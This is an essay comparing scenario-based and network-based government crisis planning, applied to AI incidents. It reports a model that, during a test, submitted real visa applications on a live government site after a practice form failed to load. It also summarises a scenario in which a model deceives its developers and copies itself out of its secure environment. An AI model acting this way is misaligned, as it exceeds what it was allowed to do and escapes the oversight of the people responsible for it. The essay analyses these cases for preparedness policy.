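# Scenario-based and network-based crisis response to unprecedented technological harms

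## Two ways to prepare for a crisis, and what makes a crisis unprecedented

Crisis response means limiting harm once a dangerous event has begun. Governments prepare for it in two main ways. In scenario-based planning, officials describe a possible event and decide who will do what if it occurs; often a single department keeps the plan. The alternative is to build a response network, a set of organisations that keep their own chains of command but share information and coordinate their actions in a crisis. The choice matters most when nobody has planned for the event, and new technologies are a likely source of such events.

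Mexico's preparations for a great earthquake are an example of scenario-based planning. The Guerrero gap is a stretch of plate boundary on the Pacific coast, about 200 kilometres long, whose north-western part has had no great earthquake since 1911. If the whole gap ruptured at once, the magnitude would be between 8.1 and 8.4, according to the Guerrero state government's *Plan Especial Sismos 2023* (2024). The federal interior ministry published a plan for this event, Plan Sismo, in 2011. Baubion (2013) describes the plan in *OECD Risk Management*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Four presidential directives order the federal agencies into action. The army and navy activate their own disaster plans, states and municipalities convene their civil protection councils, and 14 working groups, each with a coordinating agency and a list of members, divide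 up operations, logistics and administration. Mexico City also has its own plan (Mexico City government, 2019), which lists the members of the city's emergencies committee and makes the committee responsible for receiving the first damage estimates, declaring the emergency and deciding what money and materials the response needs.

In October 2026 Anthropic, a frontier developer (one of the companies that build the most capable AI models), disclosed a failure for which nobody had drawn up such a list. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department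 processed none of them and said that its systems had stayed secure. The government learned of the episode from Anthropic. Some days after the disclosure, a new White House task force on AI held its first formal meeting and put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for developers to report such incidents.

The comparison somewhat favours Mexico, since no harm came of the visa forms and Mexico City had the earthquakes of 1985 to learn from, but the gap is real. A lead agency is an organisation that a government names in advance to coordinate the response to a type of crisis, and the United States appears to have named none for AI failures. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, points out that California, New York and the European Union now require incident reports, but no federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability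 threshold. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which presented the federal standards institute's work on the subject in May, was subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space". The Commerce Department's small centre for assessing new models had no permanent leader in November, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). Despite the new reporting laws, companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

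Two Harvard researchers, Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, distinguish routine emergencies from unprecedented crises, which they and most other writers call novel crises. A routine emergency is a dangerous event of a kind that responders know from experience and have procedures for. Howitt and Leonard's *Beyond Katrina* notes that "routine" does not mean easy. A hurricane can kill many people and still be routine, because its general type is predictable enough for agencies to train, stockpile and practise. An unprecedented crisis is an event that existing procedures do not fit, such as Hurricane Katrina in 2005. New Orleans had an evacuation plan, but many residents had no car or were too infirm to leave by themselves, and people took shelter in a convention centre that nobody had prepared as a shelter. Howitt's 2012 slides, *Catastrophic Disasters*, estimate that routine emergencies make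 up at least 98 per cent of what response organisations do, which helps explain why their plans focus on such emergencies.

### The OECD's comparison

Baubion's paper compares the two approaches stage by stage. It first circulated as the OECD's *Strategic Crisis Management* (2012), a draft for a forum in Paris, and drew on a Geneva workshop of 40 people from 12 member countries, universities, companies and international bodies. Its evidence is what officials reported about their own arrangements, with a box for each country example. The paper is a useful overview of the options, but it does not measure whether either approach limited harm better than the other.

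The older kind of plan begins with a risk assessment, which each service traditionally based on past events in its own field. The health service studied pandemics, the meteorological service studied weather, and the intelligence services studied terrorism. This can easily lead to a siloed response, which a single department or sector plans and runs with little connection to others. The plan sets out standard operating procedures, which responders apply automatically when the event occurs, and a chain of command that usually runs from top to bottom. Baubion argues that no such comprehensive plan exists for a crisis without precedent. Governments should therefore invest in capabilities and in a network. A capability is something a government must be able to do in a crisis, whatever the event, such as tracing a cause or ordering a service shut down. Capability-based planning means choosing which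 capabilities to build by checking how useful each is across many different scenarios.

The older kind of training exercise tests whether staff know the protocol, the equipment works and the stocks are where they should be, and planners use the results to improve the plan. For novel crises, Baubion recommends exercises that test whether senior officials can design a response to an unfamiliar situation under stress and without a protocol. These exercises also bring together people from different agencies and companies so that they learn what the others can do. He expects trust to come only from regular contact of this kind.

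An early warning system monitors particular measurements and sets off a prearranged action when one of them crosses a threshold. An agreed sign or threshold of this kind is called a trigger. Mexico City's seismic alert, for example, gives a few seconds' notice before the shaking arrives, which can be enough to save lives and stop critical machinery. Such a system works only if someone knew beforehand what to measure. This is already a practical difficulty for AI. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when an incident in which humans lose control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. Baubion's proposed counterpart to early warning is foresight, the search for weak signals across many fields. The OECD draft's examples of foresight are thin. One is a project to let experts bet on political events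 in the Middle East, which the Pentagon abandoned in 2003 after critics denounced it as gambling on terrorism. Someone must also be persuaded to act on what foresight finds, whereas a good warning system starts the response automatically when a measurement crosses its threshold.

During a crisis, local responders in the older approach follow their procedures and ask higher levels for help when they run out of capacity. In the newer approach, central government steps in early and steers a large group of organisations, many of which do not answer to it. It first has to work out what is happening when the event does not match a known pattern, which the literature calls sense-making. Britain has a scientific advisory group, SAGE, for this purpose, and convened it for three events that had almost no science in common: the 2009 influenza pandemic, the 2010 volcanic ash cloud and the 2011 Fukushima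 nuclear accident.

Baubion describes network-based innovations as "not replacements for, but rather complements to, existing capacities", and says governments must keep the ability to handle ordinary emergencies. The OECD has kept this position in its later work, including *The Changing Face of Strategic Crisis Management* (2015). Its review *Developing adaptive capacity in crisis management by co-ordinating resources across government*, based on a 2022 survey of 27 countries, recommends that governments prepare for known hazards first and then add flexible capacities. Mexico roughly followed this approach. Four years after Plan Sismo, it published a national response plan for any catastrophic event, which aligned the separate ministries' emergency plans, according to Proyecto Mesoamérica, a regional cooperation body.

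However, Baubion also writes in the same paper that classic preparedness leads to established routine and reduces people's capacity to think outside it, which is a difficulty for the view that the two approaches complement each other. If Baubion is right, drilling a procedure makes people less able to respond when the procedure does not apply, and the two approaches partly work against each other. Howitt raised the same worry with his audience as an open question, asking whether organisations that have optimised themselves for routine emergencies can also deal with novelty. The OECD paper offers no evidence on how large this effect is.

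### Three choices inside the contrast

Baubion's two columns combine three decisions that a government can make separately: whether to plan from scenarios or capabilities, whether to involve one department or all of them, and whether to coordinate the participants by command or as a network. A response in which every relevant department and level of government works under common aims is usually called a whole-of-government response. A government that plans from scenarios does not also have to rely on a single department or coordinate by command.

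Some governments combine scenario-based planning with siloed responsibilities. Of the 27 countries in the OECD survey, 24 had a pandemic plan before COVID-19. Most of these plans assumed influenza, and they generally covered only the actions of the ministries and agencies that would normally lead. Critics of scenario planning usually have this arrangement in mind.

Plan Sismo is a scenario plan, and the OECD paper presents it as a model of the type, but it also has whole-of-government membership and orders from the president. The committee behind it included the army, the navy, the states' civil protection departments, universities and civil society groups. The rehearsals also cover hazards other than earthquakes. In the national drill of September 2025, central Mexico responded to an imaginary magnitude 8.1 earthquake, while Yucatán and several other states practised for a hurricane and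 Baja California for a tsunami (Mexico News Daily, *What you need to know about Friday’s nationwide disaster drill*).

The Netherlands plans from both scenarios and capabilities. Since 2007, a network of independent experts has written risk scenarios and scored each for its likelihood and, using ten criteria, its impact. The result is a risk register, a government's ranked list of possible emergencies. Officials then use the scenarios to work out which capabilities the country lacks. Checking that a capability is useful "across many scenarios" requires having some scenarios, so the two approaches are less opposed than they appear in the OECD's table.

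Networks also rehearse scenarios. In May 2012, 1,600 people from Swiss authorities and German agencies took part in SEISMO 12, an exercise based on a hypothetical earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7 near Basel, with a nuclear accident among the possible knock-on effects. For AI, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) has proposed regular tabletop exercises that would use scenarios to build a network of government, companies and nonprofits.

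Command and network can also coexist. During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the United States had a single national incident commander, Admiral Thad Allen, while his deputy Juliette Kayyem coordinated about 50 federal agencies with the governors and local officials of five states, as LoBianco recounts in a history of Harvard's crisis programme. The Incident Command System, the standard American structure that puts responders from many organisations under one temporary command, formalises this kind of mixture. In international humanitarian aid, the responders are independent organisations, but each sector, such as shelter or health, has a lead agency and standard procedures in place before a disaster. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* contrasts this with AI, where no international body has the job of coordinating the response to an incident.

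Keeping the choices separate matters when interpreting the evidence. When a siloed scenario plan fails, the scenario may have been wrong, the right departments may have been missing, or the command structure may have been too slow, and the failure alone does not show which. For example, about a third of the surveyed governments found the isolation, quarantine and vaccine measures in their pandemic plans less useful against COVID-19 than the more general provisions. The OECD suspects that the plans' influenza scenario was the reason, but it also reports that the crisis exposed gaps in the powers and capabilities of the ministries in charge.

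### Scale, kind and combination

Howitt and Leonard identify three sources of novelty in a crisis. An event may be far larger than anything responders have prepared for, so their procedures are right but the resources run out. It may be of a kind they have never met, so they have no procedures for it. Or several familiar emergencies may happen at once, so the procedures for one interfere with those for another. Howitt and Leonard argue that in all three cases leaders need to work differently than they do in routine emergencies.

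The 2011 Fukushima disaster was unprecedented in scale. A 14-metre tsunami overwhelmed the nuclear plant's seawall and emergency systems, three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave. As an example of a crisis that was new in kind, Howitt cites the 1995 sarin attack, when members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and responders did not know what they were looking for. Boeing's 787 airliner is an example of an unprecedented combination. It brought together new suppliers, materials and processes, which led to seven major delays in development and then, after lithium batteries caught fire, a grounding that lasted months. *The risks you can't foresee*, a 2020 article for managers by Robert Kaplan, Leonard and Annette Mikes, uses the Boeing and Fukushima cases. A North Carolina State University digest, *Imagining Unimaginable Risks*,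 summarises the article.

The three sources of novelty can overlap. That article uses Fukushima as an example of scale, but LoBianco's account of Howitt and Leonard's work uses it as an example of combination, because an earthquake, a tsunami and a nuclear accident came one after another. Leonard contributed to both classifications, and both are reasonable. The sources are more useful as questions to ask about an event than as separate categories, since a bad enough event will involve more than one. Novelty can also develop late. Howitt gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a case in which the crisis emerged gradually from what had looked like an ordinary problem.

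Howitt adds that novelty is relative to the people responding. An earthquake is a routine emergency in Japan but a novel crisis in a region that has had none in living memory. Novelty also differs between organisations. An engineer at a frontier developer may have watched models work around a broken test page many times, while the consular official who receives the resulting visa application has no idea that this is possible. A good part of the novelty of technological harms may come from this difference in knowledge, and a government could remove some of it by talking to the companies beforehand.

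Ordinary risk assessment extrapolates from past events, so it has no data to use when a new technology can fail in a new way. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem, and argues that analysts have not yet imagined many of the risks from frontier AI, let alone observed them. It recommends writing more scenarios, systematically and without requiring that anything similar has happened before. The law has a similar problem. American legislators wrote many state emergency statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, as the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* observes. The statutes' definitions of an emergency are often broad enough to cover an AI failure, but the powers they grant, such as restricting movement or commandeering property, suit the older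 dangers, and Cato is concerned that a governor could use them on AI far too freely.

Digital technology can cause harm on a large scale because thousands of organisations may run the same software. Unlike a flood, a fault in that software can affect all of them on the same day, wherever they are. Baubion argues more generally that supply chains and vital services have become more concentrated and more dependent on one another, so trouble at one node may spread through the whole system.

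Because of that same dependence, a software failure may become a combined crisis for hospitals and banks within hours, and each sector has its own regulator and plan. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes AI-enabled cyber risk as cutting across agencies, sectors and technical fields. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* finds that several offices within the Treasury alone have some role in AI security.

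None of these conditions is permanent. Howitt and Leonard note that when governments arrange for extra vehicles, shelters and staff in advance, they turn part of what would have been novel into routine preparation. A second batch of stray visa applications would be less of a surprise than the first if the officials who handled the first had recorded what they did. Technological failures are harder to prepare for this way because the next one may come from a newer model doing something different.

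## The case for scenario-based planning

Supporters of scenario-based planning agree that preparation can turn a novel event into a routine one, but they argue that officials have to describe a specific event before they can work out who would respond, with what equipment and under which law. Working from even a partly wrong description makes them settle those questions.

### Making a scenario plan

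The Standardization Administration of China's *应急预案情景构建方法* (2025), roughly "how to build scenarios for emergency plans", is a national standard in force since July 2026 that sets out the steps in unusual detail. Planners list possible events from past disasters, current trends and expert judgement, then rate each for likelihood and severity. They select severe events that many organisations would have to deal with together, preferring those that require the widest range of response tasks. Mexico had an obvious choice in a great earthquake in the Guerrero gap, which the OECD's 2012 draft describes as the country's most important threat because it could badly damage Mexico City and also cause a strong tsunami.

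The planners then write the scenario. Under the Chinese standard, it covers the place and its people, the available rescue services, the course of the event from its causes through its turning points, and the consequences, which range from deaths and power cuts to public panic. British planners write a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of an event that experts consider plausible after discarding highly unlikely extremes. This stage needs a lot of data. In 2010, Mexico's civil protection authorities built a database that combines risk maps with the location and vulnerability of hospitals, schools and other infrastructure. By 2012 it held 700 layers of hazard information, and officials could use it to estimate what a disaster would damage and whom it would affect.

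The planners derive tasks from the scenario and give each one a lead department, supporting departments, a procedure, and an inventory of the teams and equipment it needs. Plan Sismo's working groups divide the work this way. The planners also have to settle legal authority at this point, since responders may need to depart from their usual rules. Plan Sismo's presidential orders to the army and navy are contrary to normal practice, as the OECD draft notes, and the plan establishes them in advance. The planners then compare what each task requires with what the departments have, and record a remedy, a responsible department and a deadline for every shortfall.

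An earthquake itself triggers the plan. For a slower event, such as an epidemic, planners have to choose a threshold. A low one will produce false alarms, while a high one will delay the response. Finally, they rehearse the scenario and revise the plan. Under the Chinese standard, they check, among other things, whether each task could still go ahead if telephones failed or traffic blocked the roads. A plan can still be inadequate after all these steps. The OECD draft praises Plan Sismo as Mexico's first comprehensive emergency plan with clear coordination mechanisms, but questions whether it would be sufficient in a disaster of that size.

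### The advantages of deciding early

The simplest argument for scenario-based planning is that it lets governments respond faster. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, lists what a government might do about a dangerous AI system: restrict access to the model, change its settings, roll back a service that depends on it, isolate the affected computers, or ask the companies that supply the computing power to step in. For each measure, officials need to know who can authorise it and what else would stop working. They can find that out in a few weeks of ordinary meetings, but during an emergency they would have to guess, and a wrong guess could shut down a hospital's software along with the faulty model.

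A plan also makes it clear who is responsible. Britain assigns each serious risk to a lead department, an arrangement the Cabinet Office defends in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) as "a clear line of accountability". The department that handles a subject daily has the expertise, contacts and legal powers, so it also identifies the risks in that field, plans for them and leads the response. Critics say this encourages departments to work in isolation. Defenders reply that when several departments share a risk and none is in charge of it, each may expect another to act.

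Writing a scenario also exposes gaps in the law while there is still time to fix them. Australia's cyber response plan covers events that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. The Strategist applies this definition to a scenario in which an AI system coaches someone through making a biological weapon. Nothing has been breached, so the cyber plan does not fit. The same exercise shows that Australia's critical infrastructure law does not treat the computing behind frontier AI as a distinct source of risk. A few paragraphs of imagined events were enough to reveal these gaps, which a general commitment to be adaptable would probably not have done.

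Named scenarios make preparedness easier to defend politically when budgets are set. A finance ministry can weigh the price of a vaccine stockpile against a stated number of deaths. It has no comparable way to price general readiness, which is easy to cut because nobody can point to what the country has lost. The OECD draft makes the milder claim that ranking risks helps governments direct resources to the priority ones. A named threat also makes it harder for leaders to stop at a vague awareness of danger. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that American policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and the invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends might take.

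Supporters of networks want agencies and companies to practise together, but scenario planners can reply, fairly strongly, that a joint exercise needs a scenario. In June 2024 American officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms held their first joint simulation of an attack on a critical AI system, as Axios reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants said afterwards that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. They could reach that conclusion because someone had written a particular attack for them to respond to.

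Most of the case for scenario-based planning rests on experience and common sense. Its defenders do not offer a proper test, which would compare similar crises with and without a plan.

### Britain's risk register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is one of the most developed lists of scenarios and the public version of a classified assessment. It contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A lead department writes the reasonable worst case for each risk and scores it from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. Panels of outside experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the result.

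The likelihood score is the chance that the reasonable worst case will happen at least once in a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for terrorism, cyber attacks and other malicious acts, because such threats change faster. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, explains that when officials have no statistics for an attack, they estimate its likelihood by weighing the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. Each likelihood band is roughly five times as wide as the one below it.

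| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Departments score seven kinds of harm, including deaths, cost, disruption to essential services, environmental damage and public outrage, and combine the scores into one number for impact. A catastrophic pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact in the 2026 edition. The lowest likelihood band includes very rare events, since a 0.2 per cent chance in five years is roughly once in 2,500 years.

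The scores look more exact than they are. In the 2025 edition's matrix, failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water had the lowest impact score, 1. In the 2026 edition it has the highest, 5, because further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected. The government deserves credit for correcting the score, but anyone who had allocated money by the 2025 scores would have put water near the bottom of the list.

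The method discards the most extreme versions of each event, which is sensible for sizing a flood defence but less so for a technology whose worst failures nobody has yet observed. It also covers only the next few years. An attack that will become feasible in three years has almost no chance of happening within two, so it scores low, even though preparing for it might take longer than three years. The government now updates the underlying assessment more often, which helps with events that are approaching quickly, but the assessment still looks no further ahead.

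The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. A separate document covers chronic risks, which are continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. The 2026 guide gives climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as examples. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 describes 26 chronic risks. It assigns no likelihood scores, on the grounds that they work less well for systemic and enduring problems, and uses workshops about possible futures instead. Its chapter on AI discusses biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, fraud and help for cyber attackers, and mentions the design of biological weapons as a connection to another risk. It contains no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system.

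The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include such scenarios, and he did not confirm that it would. In a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. The guide published in July still classes AI as a chronic risk.

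This is reasonable for unemployment or disinformation, which build up over years, but it is a poor fit for an AI system that does serious damage in an afternoon. An acute risk comes with a worst case, a score and a list of the capabilities needed to respond, while the government says it handles chronic risks mainly through changes to policy and strategy. Two things narrow this gap. An AI-assisted cyber attack would fall under the existing cyber entries, and departments must now show how chronic risks feed into acute ones. But a sudden AI failure that is not a cyber attack still has no obvious place. The likelihood scale could accommodate one. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* puts the chance of losing control of an AI system at 10 to 20 per cent within five years. That figure is a judgement and could be far off, but it would score 4 on the British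 scale, the same as the pandemic.

### Scenario plans for AI

People began writing emergency scenarios for AI a few years ago. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the American government would cope with three of them. In the first, a powerful system escapes its developer's control. In the second, a foreign power steals an advanced model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy. In the third, users get around a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. For each threat, they described a plausible course of events, asked how the government would detect and respond to it, and noted what was missing.

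In the loss-of-control scenario, a company lets its newest model automate much of its research, partly because it fears that a less careful competitor will do so first. Research speeds up tenfold. The safety teams begin to worry that the model could break out of its secure environment and copy itself to a remote data centre, and that they could not tell if it were deceiving them. Some employees are alarmed, but they do not know whom in government to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They also call for government inspectors inside the companies, a dedicated preparedness unit, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. The United States still has no federal plan of this kind.

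RAND's 2025 work on loss of control found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and it suggests why they are hard to set. Specialists do not agree on which abilities would make a model uncontrollable or on what the best warning signs are. Governments rely largely on tests that developers run themselves, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. RAND therefore recommends starting with a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers prepare ways to contain a model quickly, because containment may fail if the model has already gained control of significant resources. Planners thus have a scenario for loss of control and a provisional list of tasks, but no trigger for an emergency response.

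China, often said to be further ahead, mentions AI security only once in the published version of its February 2025 national emergency plan, which replaced one from 2005. The mention, in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, is in a long list of things that local governments and departments should monitor. The Strategist overstates this when it describes the plan as the first national plan to list AI security as a potential disaster alongside earthquakes and cyber attacks. The plan defines four classes of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to social security. It counts cyber and data security incidents as accidents and puts the central cyberspace office in charge of coordinating the response to them. It does not name AI incidents in any class or name a body to lead on them.

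If an AI failure involved a network break-in, the cyberspace office would presumably handle it anyway. The Strategist also mentions separate Chinese guidelines that grade AI incidents by severity and set out a four-phase response, so the national plan may not be China's only preparation. But the plan by itself directs officials to watch for AI trouble without specifying how to respond.

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework, which is organised by hazard, but AI does not clearly fit any of its hazard categories. The Strategist argues for an explicit AI category and a dedicated plan. It argues, independently of what China has done, that AI incidents would otherwise probably go to the cyber minister, who would call in the wrong experts and use the wrong playbook. The proposed plan would also introduce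 AI developers and data centre operators to Australia's emergency managers before a crisis, which is close to what supporters of network-based response want.

AI companies also do a kind of scenario planning. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the event would most likely be a cyber attack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. According to the copy of the report in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of potential scenarios and said that it does not treat them as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. The planning includes worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and the executives hope to shape the laws that would follow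 a disaster. From the published account, the planning seems to deal more with the political aftermath than with stopping the harm.

### Fantasy documents

The best-known criticism of such plans is the sociologist Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke studied plans for things that nobody had ever done successfully, such as cleaning up an enormous oil spill at sea, evacuating Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant, or protecting civilians in a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents". The planners had no relevant experience, so they drew on events that looked similar. For instance, they assumed that people fleeing radiation would behave as they do in an ordinary evacuation. The plans reassured regulators and the public by making a danger look manageable, which made it easier for the organisation to carry on.

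Planners concede part of this. In the preface to its scenario standard, the Standardization Administration of China admits that emergency plans are often low in quality, poorly targeted and not very practical. Its remedy is for planners to tie every task to a named department and to real teams and equipment, then check whether the steps could be finished in the time available. Britain relies on outside challenge and rehearsal, and the Cabinet Office says it has now run the country's largest ever national pandemic exercise. Rehearsal is the better answer to Clarke, provided the exercise can go badly and the organisers admit it when it does.

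For an earthquake this is enough, since responders can practise most of the tasks and have done many of them before. Loss of control over an AI system is much closer to Clarke's cases. RAND says that containing such an event requires advances in technical AI safety, so a plan that told an agency to contain the model might assign it a task that nobody knows how to perform. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems, as Semafor reported in *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). To be accurate, a scenario plan for AI would have to mark which of its tasks are still research problems.

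### Planning for the last crisis

Another common complaint is that the list of scenarios reflects whatever went wrong most recently, and Britain's register provides plenty of evidence for this. According to the UK Government's 2026 guide, a new entry on digital failure builds on the global IT outage of July 2024, the entry on power cuts includes lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, and an entry on cyber attacks against water systems follows reported attacks on that sector. The guide also gives hantavirus as an example of an emerging disease, two months after an outbreak on a ship forced Britain to evacuate more than 20 of its nationals.

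Planners can reasonably learn from recent events, but the register also includes dangers that were not added because of a recent disaster. Severe space weather has been on it since 2011, as the National Audit Office notes, although solar activity mostly causes no tangible disruption. Mexico wrote Plan Sismo for a stretch of fault where part of the boundary had been quiet for a century. After COVID-19, the British planners based their pandemic scenario on an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill, rather than just replacing influenza with another coronavirus. They also consider all five routes by which a disease can spread.

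The planners' more important reply is that a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. The 2025 register states that no assessment can identify every possible risk, and that the government uses its scenarios as a representative sample to prepare for common consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, whatever the cause. Wasil and colleagues similarly write of their AI scenarios that "reality will always fail to conform perfectly to a scenario". How much preparation for one event helps with another is an empirical question, and the UK's influenza plan is the obvious test.

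The stray visa applications of 2026 fit none of the three scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, because nobody stole a model or built a weapon, and the system had not escaped its developer's control in the sense the scenario describes. The proposed hotline would still have been useful, since a puzzled consular official could have called it for advice. This supports the claim that a wrong scenario can lead to the right preparation. Critics can respond that a government could have set up a hotline without predicting which emergency it would be used for.

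## The case for response networks

Supporters of response networks would apply the critics' point about the hotline to most preparation. A government cannot know which unprecedented crisis it will face, but it can find out who has useful knowledge, equipment and legal powers, and get those people used to working together beforehand.

### Where plans run out

Since no ready-made plan can exist for an unprecedented crisis, the OECD draft recommends that governments prepare responders to improvise. Supporters of networks can accept that scenario plans are useful, but they argue that every plan stops applying at some point, and that what responders can do after that depends on whom they can call.

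The people worth calling work in many different organisations. Private companies run most of the critical infrastructure in many OECD countries, and privatisation and decentralisation have left central governments with fewer ways to act directly. *Crisis Management from a Relational Perspective* (2024) argues that the dispersal of policymaking has gradually made states less able to handle public affairs alone. *Managing Crises Collaboratively* (Nohrstedt, Bynander and colleagues, 2018), a review of 74 academic articles, reports that researchers counted 580 organisations in the response to hurricanes Katrina and Rita and 1,607 in the response to the September 11 attacks. It is hard to imagine a plan that named all of them in advance.

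Harm also crosses borders between countries and between ministries' areas of responsibility. Ansell, Boin and Keller (2010), in *Managing Transboundary Crises*, give pandemics, cyber attacks and long infrastructure failures as examples. A health ministry can reorganise its hospitals, but it usually cannot tell an electricity company whom to reconnect first or make a foreign software firm withdraw an update. Boin (2018), in *The Transboundary Crisis*, argues that arrangements that work reasonably well for a crisis within one set of borders are unlikely to work for one that crosses them.

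This last argument is more about how widely an event spreads than how new it is. A winter storm can cut off power in two countries and still be a routine emergency, while the stray visa applications of 2026 were a new kind of problem but reached only one department. A network is worth having even for familiar events if they spread widely, and only the claim about plans depends on the event being unprecedented.

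### How a network responds

Suppose hospitals use an AI model to order medicines, a power company uses the same model to schedule repairs, and a faulty update makes it unreliable. The hospitals notice missing deliveries, and the power company notices crews turning up at the wrong places. Each organisation would probably treat this as its own problem. A network response begins by pooling such reports so that somebody can notice that the hospitals and the power company depend on the same supplier. South Korea pools reports through a system that connects 34 organisations and collects disaster information in real time.

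The participants then need a common account of what they know, what they do not know and which explanations are still possible. Health officials may see a supply shortage, the cyber agency may suspect an attack, and the developer may be sure it is only a bug. They do not have to settle every disagreement, but without a common account they may get in each other's way. For example, the developer might wipe the affected servers for a clean restart while the cyber agency still needs them as evidence.

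Next they divide the tasks according to who has the skills and the legal powers. The hospitals order by telephone, the developer restores the previous version of the model, and the cyber agency looks for signs of an intrusion. Each organisation keeps its own chain of command, so the coordinator mostly has to persuade. This is why the OECD draft calls for network members to agree on common objectives and values beforehand. If everyone has accepted that protecting life comes before restoring normal business, the power company can send its crews to the hospitals first without waiting for instructions.

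The participants soon find out who is missing. For example, the medicines may be in the warehouse of a wholesaler no emergency planner has ever met. The network can bring the wholesaler in that afternoon if one of its members knows whom to call. Finally, the participants compare the results with what they expected. If the previous version of the model fails too, they can rule out the update as the cause and return to the reports. They may have to repeat the sequence several times.

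### Four components

Ansell, Boin and Keller propose four components for a system that can do this. Nohrstedt and colleagues summarise them as follows. Distributed sense-making means combining the conflicting ways people in different organisations define the problem. Networked coordination means having institutions that support cooperation between those organisations. Surge capacity is the ability to get extra people and supplies to where responders need them. Formal scaling procedures make clear who makes decisions as the crisis grows.

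In the hospital example, distributed sense-making would reveal the common supplier, and networked coordination would keep the developer and the cyber agency from undoing each other's work. Surge capacity would provide enough staff to take orders by telephone, and the scaling procedures would determine when ministers step in.

Surge capacity depends on coordination as well as stockpiles. *Managing Transboundary Crises: Requirements for a Dynamic Response*, a related paper, argues that researchers usually treat capacity as a fixed set of skills, resources and infrastructure, and should pay more attention to how quickly authorities can share and recombine them. For example, spare ventilators in one region do little for patients in another unless someone has arranged to move them.

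Scaling procedures are a kind of plan, since they determine in advance who takes over and when. The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Supporters of networks, like scenario planners, want to write procedures, but for organising a response rather than for handling a particular event.

Ansell and colleagues draw on lessons from past crises, and their four components make a sensible checklist. But they call their paper exploratory and aim to start a discussion. They don't try to show that systems with all four components limit harm better than others.

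### Three ways to govern a network

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) distinguishes three ways of running a network. Under shared governance, the members make all the decisions together and have roughly equal power. Under a lead organisation, one member with enough resources and standing coordinates the others and makes the main decisions, as a police department is likely to do in community policing. The third option is a separate coordinating body, called a network administrative organisation, which exists only to run the network and provides no services of its own. It can be a single person or an office with a director, staff and a board.

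Which of these works best depends, they argue, on four conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for coordinating skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | widespread | few | high | low |
| Lead organisation | low overall, centred on the lead | moderate | moderately low | moderate |
| Separate body | moderate, with members monitoring the body | moderate to many | moderately high | high |

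Provan and Kenis derived these propositions from earlier research and their own observations, mostly of health services, social services and business. *Modes of Network Governance Revisited*, a review of 15 years of empirical papers that cite them, concludes that researchers have widely adopted the vocabulary but that the theory needs more testing.

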